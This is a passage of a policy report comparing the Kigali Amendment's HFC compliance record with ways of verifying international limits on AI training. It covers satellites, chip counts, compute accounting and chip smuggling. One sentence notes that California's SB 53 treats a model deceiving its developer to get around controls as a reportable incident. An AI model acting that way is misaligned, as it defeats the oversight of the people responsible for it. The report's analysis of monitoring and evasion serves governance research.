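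Manufacturers often redesign a product when they change its refrigerant, which is a good time to improve its efficiency. The Multilateral Fund has set aside money for this. But the Amendment limits only HFCs, and a country could meet every limit while still using inefficient air conditioners. The 1°C figure is therefore an estimate of what the treaty and separate energy policies could achieve together.

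### What HFC-23 and smuggling take away

The published estimates assume full compliance and mostly leave out HFC-23. Two of the known problems can be expressed in CO2e a year:

- **Unexplained HFC-23:** about 10,000 tonnes of gas, or 148 million tonnes CO2e
- **Smuggling into the EU:** up to about 30 million tonnes CO2e, on the campaigners' estimate

The total is about 178 million tonnes. The table compares it with the yearly benefit, again assuming the benefit grows in a straight line from 2020.

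| Comparison | Benefit in 2025 (million tonnes CO2e) | Losses as a share | Benefit in 2050 (million tonnes CO2e) | Losses as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 520–720 | 25–34% | 3,100–4,300 | 4–6% |
| Existing laws and trends | 170–430 | 41–107% | 1,000–2,600 | 7–18% |

The losses may now be as large as the Amendment's entire benefit beyond existing laws and trends. The actual benefit in 2025 was probably smaller than the table shows, because developing countries' first limits began only in 2024 and old equipment keeps leaking. By 2050, the same losses would equal a modest share of the benefit.

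The smuggling figure is an upper estimate of the harm. Most of the smuggled gas comes from China, and it still counts towards China's production limit if the factory declared it. In that case, smuggling moves gas into Europe without raising the world total the treaty allows. The gas also leaks over many years, not all at once.

HFC-23 is a more definite loss. Suppose the unexplained 10,000 tonnes a year continued from 2025 to 2100. A rough estimate of the warming takes three steps:

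1. It takes about 12,400 tonnes to raise the concentration by one part per trillion. After 75 years, allowing for the gas that breaks down, the concentration would be about 50 parts per trillion higher.
2. In 2020 HFC-23 caused about 0.0066 W/m² of heating at a concentration of some 33 parts per trillion, or 0.0002 W/m² for each part. Another 50 parts would add about 0.01 W/m².
3. In the Kigali scenario, heating of 0.09–0.10 W/m² goes with warming of about 0.05°C in 2050. At that ratio, 0.01 W/m² would cause about 0.005°C.

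The oceans warm slowly, so the figure for 2100 could be closer to 0.01°C. Either way, it is only a few percent of the 0.24–0.40°C that the controls as a whole avoid, but it would add an eighth to a quarter to the 0.04°C that the other HFCs would still cause.

These losses reduce the additional benefit that the duty to destroy HFC-23 should have brought. They don't reduce the 0.3–0.5°C estimate, because the calculation didn't include that gas.

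The loss could be much larger if a big country stopped complying. In the middle scenario, China emits 0.9–1.3 billion tonnes in 2050, compared with about 0.43 billion under the Amendment. If China met its Kigali limits only on paper and its emissions followed the middle scenario, the world would lose roughly 0.5–0.9 billion tonnes of avoided emissions a year, three to five times the current losses from HFC-23 and smuggling.

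### Faster cuts

The parties can agree to tighten the schedule. They have done this before, as IGSD points out. The original Protocol required a 50% cut in CFCs over 12 years, and the parties later raised this to 75% and then 100%. The EU's phase-out already goes further than Kigali.

Velders and colleagues calculated the effects of two extreme scenarios, which show the most that faster cuts could achieve. In the first, the world stopped making HFCs in 2023. In the second, all HFC emissions stopped that year, including leaks from existing equipment.

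| Scenario | Heating effect in 2050 (W/m²) | HFC warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kigali Amendment | 0.09–0.10 | 0.04°C |
| No production after 2023 | 0.03 | 0.01°C |
| No emissions after 2023 | 0.01 | 0.004°C |

Ending all HFC production in 2023 would have avoided only another 0.03°C of warming by 2100, and any realistic proposal would avoid less. The 2018 assessment similarly found that warming from HFCs would have stayed below 0.02°C throughout the century if production had stopped in 2020. Most of the benefit in 2100 therefore depends on countries keeping to the limits they have already accepted. Faster cuts would matter more for warming around mid-century than in 2100.

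A tighter limit also does not reduce HFC use in countries that are already below it. China's recent use appears to be about 28% below its limit, so bringing forward its 10% cut from 2029 would only have stopped use from growing back towards the limit. To reduce China's emissions soon, the parties would have to agree on a cut of more than 28%, or China's government would have to issue smaller quotas on its own.

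### Recovering gas from old equipment

The two extreme scenarios differ only in whether gas already in equipment escapes, so comparing them shows how much that gas matters. HFCs that were in equipment in 2023 would cause about 0.02 W/m² of heating in 2050 if they leaked as usual, about a fifth of all HFC heating under the Amendment. By 2100 their warming effect would fall to about 0.006°C. Recovering them would therefore help most in the next few decades.

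Campaigners give a much larger figure. Theodoridi, Hillbrand and colleagues estimated in *The 90 Billion Ton Opportunity* (2022), which IGSD quotes, that 61 billion tonnes CO2e of refrigerants and similar gases were in use or would be produced by 2050, rising to 91 billion by 2100. They argued that better management could keep a significant portion of this out of the air.

The 61 billion tonnes is an estimate of the gas available, not of what countries could recover. It also includes CFCs and HCFCs, so it isn't directly comparable with the Amendment's benefit. If countries kept a third of it from escaping, they would avoid about 20 billion tonnes of emissions, within the 15–39 billion that the Amendment might avoid by 2050 beyond what existing laws and trends would.

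Governments could require technicians to repair leaks and collect the gas from machines before scrapping them. They could also build regional plants to clean or destroy the gas. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Multilateral Fund is helping 127 developing countries count their banks of unwanted gas and plan how to collect it. In November 2026 the parties approved another technology for destroying HFCs, which uses an electric arc and steam.

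Recovering the gas is difficult in practice because it is spread over a very large number of machines. Completely emptying a scrapped air conditioner that holds 1 kilogram of R-410A keeps about 2.1 tonnes of CO2e out of the air, so technicians would have to empty nearly 480,000 of them to avoid a million tonnes. A chemical plant could avoid the same amount by destroying 68 tonnes of HFC-23.

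## What independent evidence could check rules on AI

No form of evidence about AI has all the advantages of measuring HFCs in the air. Satellite images can reveal large data centres without their owners' consent, but not what the computers inside are doing. Inspectors or monitoring devices could check this, but only if a government lets them in. The nearest equivalent to a global emissions total is a count of the world's advanced AI chips, but current counts are too uncertain to reveal a single forbidden project.

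Researchers call this kind of checking AI verification. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines it as the ability to confirm independently how developers trained an AI system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. Much of the research concerns possible limits on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into an AI model. Most of this has usually gone into training, in which a developer adjusts the model using large amounts of data. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips for months.

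### What made air measurements valuable

Air measurements exposed the HFC-23 gap because they had three advantages over governments' reports:

- Scientists did not need China's consent to estimate its emissions, because the wind carries the gas to a station in South Korea.
- The global total includes every source, even a factory that nobody has reported.
- Other scientists can check the result with different instruments, as they did with satellite data.

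The table compares the main kinds of evidence about AI on these points.

| Evidence | Works without consent? | Includes hidden activity? | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Yes, using sales and customs data | Counts hidden chips but does not locate them | Yes, if the data are public |
| Satellite images | Yes | Large sites only | Yes |
| Electricity records | No, utilities must share them | Sometimes | Only with the same records |
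| Inspections | No | Only at sites that inspectors can enter | Only with the same access |
| Monitoring hardware | No | No | Only by approved inspectors |
| Outside testing of models | Yes, for public products | No | Yes, for public products |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, though employers can obstruct them | Yes, if someone who knows speaks up | No |

### A training run seen from outside

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more (1 followed by 26 zeros), and a developer secretly carries one out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the compute involved:

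operations = peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds × number of chips

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

Each H100 can draw 700 watts. A whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates by a research group that tracks AI hardware. The site would therefore need about 40 megawatts (MW):

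29,000 × 700 W × 2 ≈ 40 MW

An outsider could probably find a site of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small stands out.

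The 10 MW figure comes from a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, warns that even very large data centres can look too ordinary to identify unless the analyst already knows where they are. Some Amazon designs, for example, may not show clear signs of cooling.

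Even after finding the site, an outsider could not tell that it was training a forbidden model. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335–1,325 worldwide, and most of their work is probably lawful. The developer might not need a separate site. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest data centre by compute in an Epoch AI database, has chips equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. At the same efficiency, it could complete the run in less than three days, or in 100 days with under 3% of its chips.

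### How the signal weakens

The size of the limit makes a large difference to what an outsider can see. Among the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The same calculation for each size gives:

| Operations | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Power | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|
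| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | Very likely |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | Probably |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | No |

More efficient training methods move a project down this table. If a developer found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the run would need only 4 MW and would be legal under a limit of 10²⁶. To keep covering models with the same abilities, governments would have to lower the limit to 10²⁵, where satellites are much less useful.

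Spreading the hardware has a similar effect. Ten sites with 2,900 chips each would use 4 MW per site. At about 1 MW, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 12-metre container can hold 100 chips. Linking distant sites makes training harder, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. They therefore recommended focusing on chips instead of searching for secret data centres.

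A developer can also stay below a training limit, then improve the model after training by training it further or letting it do more calculation for each answer. From outside, this work can look the same as serving ordinary customers, and there may be no distinct 100-day run to find. One of the proposals also limits later training, to 10²³ operations, but a run that small would need only about 29 H100s for 100 days.

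### What images and electricity records can show

Satellite images are better for checking claims about construction than for measuring compute. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared the announcement with a satellite image taken less than three weeks earlier, in which parts of the foundations were still missing. The steelwork did not seem close to complete until August.

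Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, but not precisely. Their estimate for xAI's original Colossus data centre in Memphis was 200–500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. At 40 MW for every 29,000 chips, the gap between the low and high estimates would be enough to power more than 200,000 chips.

Still, this method works in countries that publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (updated in November 2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 H100 chips, with 170 MW of electrical power for its computing equipment. Epoch AI combined satellite images with company statements and information about Chinese chip supply. It also publishes its methods, so other researchers can repeat the work.

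Electricity records could help confirm a suspicion, because data centres draw power steadily day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and outsiders need a utility or government to supply the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy when they also had data on network traffic and chip activity. But an operator trying to cheat could disguise the work, and the extra data come from inside the data centre.

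### Checking what the chips have run

Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggested that international inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This would confirm where the declared chips were, but it would not show what they were computing or reveal undeclared data centres. Inspectors would also need the government's permission, as they do for visits under the Montreal Protocol.

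An operator could show what its chips were doing by accounting for all their working time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this "compute accounting". The operator provides a verifiable record of every job and shows that the jobs add up to the data centre's capacity.

Suppose a site has 50,000 chips like those in the earlier example. In 100 days they can perform about 1.73 × 10²⁶ operations. If the operator proves that 1.5 × 10²⁶ went into permitted work, only 0.23 × 10²⁶ remain, too few for the forbidden run. But five such sites would together have over 1.1 × 10²⁶ unexplained operations, which would be enough. Inspectors would have to add up the remainders across sites, because otherwise a developer could split one run among the sites without being detected.

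Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described three technical ways to check such records:

- Security features inside the chips could sign a record of each job.
- Separate devices could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure power use, while a trusted computer repeated parts of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

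*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead of each chip. This would avoid relying on the chips' own security, but the proposal explicitly excludes undeclared computers.

None of these methods is ready to be used against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the technical checks until researchers had made substantial progress. Security built into chips has a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Designers can rarely fix such flaws in finished chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid that expense, but governments might need millions of them and would want proof that they were not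 tools for spying.

A simpler option is to restrict the connections between chips. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across several groups of chips. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to the developer's code.

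In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. States would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trusted to examine sensitive information. The forecast covers technical and political difficulties, but assumes that governments fund the work and allow the monitoring hardware to be installed.

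### Testing models and hearing from staff

Outside testing, by contrast, checks what a finished model can do. Anyone with access to a public AI product can test it for dangerous abilities without asking the developer, and others can repeat the test as long as the developer has not changed the model. The results do not show how much compute went into training, and they do not cover models that a company or army uses only internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers and give them a safer version.

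Testing unreleased models requires the developer's cooperation, and testers need to know they have the same model the developer is using. Secure hardware could help with this. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this approach with the developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, so that the institute and Anthropic could run a test without revealing confidential material to each other. But current chips may not protect such a test from a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart also described the science of testing models as still in its early stages.

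Whistleblowers could reveal things that neither satellites nor public tests can detect, such as a small hidden data centre. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, an older model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. These lists probably leave out many people who built and maintained the data centres.

Baker and colleagues considered whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. People can report wrongdoing without their employer's consent, but a programme works better if staff regularly meet inspectors in person, and a government can prevent those meetings. A state could also limit a secret project to a few loyal people, especially as AI takes over more of the engineering. Inspectors could also question staff, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*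 (2025) suggests, and look for inconsistencies between their accounts.

National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without consent. But they rarely reveal their sources, so other countries may have to take their word for what they found. That is a serious disadvantage compared with air measurements, which scientists in several countries can examine.

### Is there a global total for AI?

The strongest objection to comparing AI with HFCs is that HFCs from every country mix in the atmosphere, where they can be measured, while AI activity doesn't collect anywhere. A hidden data centre could train a model without affecting any global measurement. If every government under-reported its AI activity, no measurement would show that the reported total was too low.

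Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips exist and compare that number with what owners declare. This is possible because very few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Epoch AI has already done much of this. Using its data, Koopmanschap and Barten compared a world total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips with what was known about their owners:

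| | Million chips |
|---|---|
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.1 |
| Other owners, including unknown ones | 3.4 |
| World total | 20.2 |

They thought researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. It is also easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the total to specific data centres, although it had looked only for large ones.

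An error of a million chips would be about 5% of the total. If those chips performed like the H100s in the example, they could carry out about 34 of the forbidden training runs at the same time. One run would need only 0.14% of the world's chips. The chip count could therefore reveal a very large hidden stockpile, but a single secret training run would be far too small to notice. By comparison, the HFC-23 gap was about 17 times the uncertainty in the observed total.

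The chip total is also less independent than an air measurement and closer to an HFC inventory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that it comes from company accounts and statements, analysts' research and media reports. Sellers' records can still expose false declarations by buyers, unless both have the same reason to lie. Customs data provide another check, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses them to estimate which countries have the chips. The ownership estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, so some of these may be counted under other owners.

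Governments could make the total much more accurate by requiring manufacturers to track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. The few countries where the manufacturers operate would have to consent, and buyers would have to cooperate with later checks. Koopmanschap and Barten argued that if such tracking worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before it began.

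Even a perfect count of chips would measure their capacity rather than their actual use. HFC consumption has a similar weakness as a measure of emissions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, including power that often belongs to other companies. Inspectors would still need records from inside the data centres to learn whether any of it went into a forbidden run.

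### From a discrepancy to a response

The history of HFC-23 suggests that independent evidence can show that reports are wrong without identifying who is responsible or making anyone act. More than half of the gap has still not been traced to a location, and the parties have mostly asked for more analysis.

A shortfall in the chip count would leave the same uncertainty. If declarations covered 100,000 fewer chips than manufacturers were estimated to have sold, several countries or companies could be hiding them, or the estimate could be wrong. An image of an undeclared data centre would make it easier to assign responsibility because it shows a particular place, but the owner could say the computers were doing something else.

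Proof of a forbidden training run might not show who was responsible. Companies often rent computing power, so investigators might have to establish whether the data centre's owner or its customer broke the rules, and whether a government had supported them. Baker and colleagues suggested requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they discover. If a company or government failed to report a violation it could reasonably have detected, others could treat that as a sign that it was involved.

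They also listed steps governments could take when the evidence is unclear, from asking for an explanation to demanding a closer inspection or a temporary shutdown. All of these steps depend on governments' willingness to confront one another, which better sensors cannot guarantee.

Independent evidence has led to action in a local dispute over xAI's Colossus data centre. The authorities had offered the company permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in spring 2025 showed 35. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. A satellite image from October showed 12. Anyone could count the turbines, and there was no doubt about whose they were.

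## Reporting, smuggling and treaty drafting: what carries over to AI rules

The Kigali record suggests that an existing treaty or organisation could help more with the parts of AI that resemble ordinary trade, such as chip sales, than with what happens inside a company, such as training a model. Familiar tools would not be enough even for chips, since smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand advanced chips into China by the end of 2025 despite US export controls. AI rules also face problems that HFC rules did not, because models are easy to copy and governments may see them as a military advantage.

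### Proposals to use existing bodies

Most proposals would create a new AI body modelled on an existing one. The best known is an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Academics, companies and leaders including the UN Secretary-General proposed it in mid-2023, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A related proposal draws on the UN's aviation and shipping agencies and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

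Critics of the nuclear model object that governments don't agree on the risks of AI, that software is intangible and that the IAEA has failed. The 2025 paper answers the objection about intangibility by comparing a training run to uranium enrichment, a physical process that inspectors can monitor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that many researchers think that copying any single institution would be wrong and that several overlapping bodies may share the work. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also recommends building on existing mechanisms without replicating them.

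Governments have less often used an existing agreement for AI itself. One example is their discussion of autonomous weapons, held since 2014 under a 1980 treaty on conventional arms. They could also use the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and related technology. But its members have struggled to agree on which items to control, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

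AI rules could also be developed in the same order as the ozone treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Vienna Convention concentrated on research and left restrictions to later protocols. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later, and no country has withdrawn from either treaty.

Governments had not agreed on binding limits for advanced AI by early December 2026. After a September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

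On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use for good purposes. The plan faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report. The G20 would give the compact a place to meet, but it has no treaty, permanent secretariat or inspectors, so the compact would still need a system for checking compliance.

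### Does it help if the new problem resembles the old one?

One hypothesis is that borrowed rules work best where the new problem resembles the old one, and much of the Kigali record fits it. The parties already knew how to license and count refrigerants, and almost all of them report meeting their first HFC targets. Results are weakest for HFC-23, a by-product that does not appear in trade records.

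Smuggling is evidence against the hypothesis. HFC smugglers in Europe trade ordinary refrigerants across borders, and import licences are meant to control that trade. The illegal production of CFC-11 in eastern China is also evidence against it, because the Protocol had been controlling that gas for decades.

HFC-23 does not fit perfectly either. It was already a by-product in the years of the carbon credits, when reports matched the air measurements. The loss of the carbon-credit money and of independent checks could therefore explain the later gap just as well as the problem's unfamiliarity does.

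This evidence suggests that resemblance helped governments count the legal supply but did not stop people from cheating where cheating was profitable. Resemblance may matter more for correcting a failure than for preventing one. CFC-11 emissions fell quickly after scientists detected them, probably in part because any new production for foam was clearly illegal. These are inferences from one treaty, and a few cases cannot separate the effects of familiarity, money and enforcement.

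LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* explains more generally that lawmakers often regulate a proxy, something easier to measure than the harm they care about, and that the rule fails when the proxy stops working as intended. HFC consumption is a reasonable proxy for future refrigerant leaks but a poor one for HFC-23 emissions. LawAI gives the example of compute thresholds, which AI laws often use as a proxy for what a model can do.

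For AI, the hypothesis would favour using customs and export-control bodies for chips. Aviation regulators' experience with accident reports could help with AI incidents, but no existing treaty body has long experience of measuring what an AI model can do.

### Developers reporting on themselves

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes self-reporting as the least intrusive way to monitor compliance. It is also hard to avoid because, as Chatham House (2026) points out, private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. Governments depend on AI developers for this data much as they depend on chemical plants for HFC-23 data.

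The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 turn this dependence into legal duties. The table compares their rules for the most advanced general-purpose models with the Kigali rules on HFC-23.

| | Kigali Amendment | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Governments, using data from plants | Developers | Developers |
| Which activities | Plants that make HCFCs or HFCs | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
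| Main reports | Yearly emissions from each plant | Notice that a model meets the threshold, and reports of serious incidents | Safety framework (large developers only), model reports and serious incidents |
| Time limit for incidents | None | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Outside check | Only if the country agrees | The European Commission can demand information and test the model | No compulsory audit |

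A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU threshold but below California's.

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 give officials more power over a company than the Montreal Protocol's committee has over a country. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, while the treaty's rules on HFC-23 include no similar protection.

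However, a developer can report only the incidents it notices. In California, reportable incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Suppose two companies each have 20 reportable incidents a year. One monitors its models closely and finds 15, while the other finds two. If both report honestly, the careful company will look more than seven times as dangerous.

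The ozone treaty has a similar bias, because the Secretariat is more likely to catch overstated consumption than missed imports. The comparison with AI is an inference, but it suggests AI rules should require a minimum level of monitoring as well as reports of whatever a company finds.

Placing these reports under an international body could weaken them. If companies reported to governments and governments passed on summaries, a government could withhold an incident at a company it wanted to protect. Inspections would reduce that risk, but countries may resist them. *Governing dual-use technologies* links the Biological Weapons Convention's failure to add a verification protocol partly to concerns about proprietary information, which AI companies also have.

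### Smuggled AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are meant to keep the chips from particular buyers, whereas HFC quotas limit total sales. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so Chinese authorities have little reason to stop them at the border. In Europe, by contrast, the importing countries enforce the HFC quotas.

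Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Epoch AI compares its figures with earlier ones by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology:

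| Estimate | Period | Central figure (chips) | 90% range (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 191,000–1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips is equivalent to 660,000 H100s in computing power because many of the chips were newer and faster. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted part of the CNAS method.

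Epoch AI used two approaches. The first adds up chips in criminal cases and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then allows for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected. The share detected makes an enormous difference:

- If investigators found 80% of the trade: 282,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 350,000
- If they found 10%: 282,000 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 2.8 million

These sums assume every allegation is true, which Epoch AI does not. Its central assumption for detection is about 25%, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

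The second approach multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For example, 75 sellers handling 1,500 chips a year each would handle 112,500 in total. If 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, about 137,000 chips would be smuggled a year. But there is little evidence for each of these numbers. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

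One disputed case accounts for 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the first approach. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, had imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model had allowed for the possibility that none of these chips reached China, but Nvidia's statement makes that more likely.

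Trade records provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the European HFC data, by contrast, the exporter recorded more than the importer. The difference makes sense if HFC smugglers hide goods when they arrive and chip smugglers hide them when they leave. But as with HFCs, part of the server gap could be legal trade that passed through a third country.

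### What the prosecutions show

Chip smugglers also use the methods of HFC smugglers: false labels, front companies and transit countries. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). That is about 0.4% of the earlier $3.2 billion gap in the trade records.

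The largest American case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025.

They also allege that the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. During an audit in August 2025, the manufacturer's staff counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Before a government inspection that December, a security camera recorded people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. One defendant, a broker, pleaded guilty in November 2026. A co-founder of Super Micro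 has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is still at large.

An inspector who only counts boxes could miss this kind of fraud. Checking that the machines work and testing the identity of the chips inside would make the fraud harder.

In August 2026 Taiwan also charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers, the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The main American charge in chip-smuggling cases carries up to 20 years in prison, while the first person prosecuted for smuggling HFCs into the United States received ten days.

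The profits may still attract smugglers. In two cases on Epoch AI's list, chips worth about $50 million resold for $103 million and chips worth $180 million resold for $230 million, markups of 106% and 28% before other costs. The French refrigerant buyer described earlier made 126%.

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computers in other countries. Refrigerant rules never faced this problem, because HFCs have to be physically delivered to their users. Renting was generally legal in 2026 if the computers' owner was headquartered outside China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such remote access (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The department also announced licence requirements for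 chip exports to five more countries.

Smuggling could do more damage to an AI agreement than it does to Kigali. Even if the campaigners' higher estimates of HFC smuggling are right, the EU would still be well within its limit. But by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, enough computing power has been smuggled for ten simultaneous training runs like the forbidden 29,000-chip run described earlier.

### Words such as "practicable"

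Like Kigali's duty to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", the AI laws contain terms that leave room for argument:

| Law | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design | How much effort and cost is reasonable |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity | Which attackers the protection must stop |
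| SB 53, large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Which risk thresholds the developer chooses |

Lawmakers have good reasons to use flexible terms, because a fixed rule could require a measure that does not work for a new kind of model, or let a company stop once it had done the minimum. But under SB 53, a developer could choose a weak threshold and comply with it.

The United States made the HFC-23 duty more precise by limiting emissions to 0.1% of the intended product. AI has no comparable measure of safety. The compute thresholds are precise, but they are based on how much computation is used to train a model, not how dangerous the model is, and more efficient training can bring a capable model below them.

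It may be better to keep the duty flexible but specify the evidence required. An HFC-23 rule could require continuous measurements and a record of every hour the incinerator was off. An AI rule could similarly specify the tests a developer must run, the records it must keep and who can inspect them. This is an inference from the HFC-23 dispute, in which officials lack both plant data and a clear standard.

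The thresholds also need a quick way to change. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on gases it already controls without ratifying again. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold. In California, a state department recommends changes and the legislature decides whether to make them.

### Domestic law before a treaty

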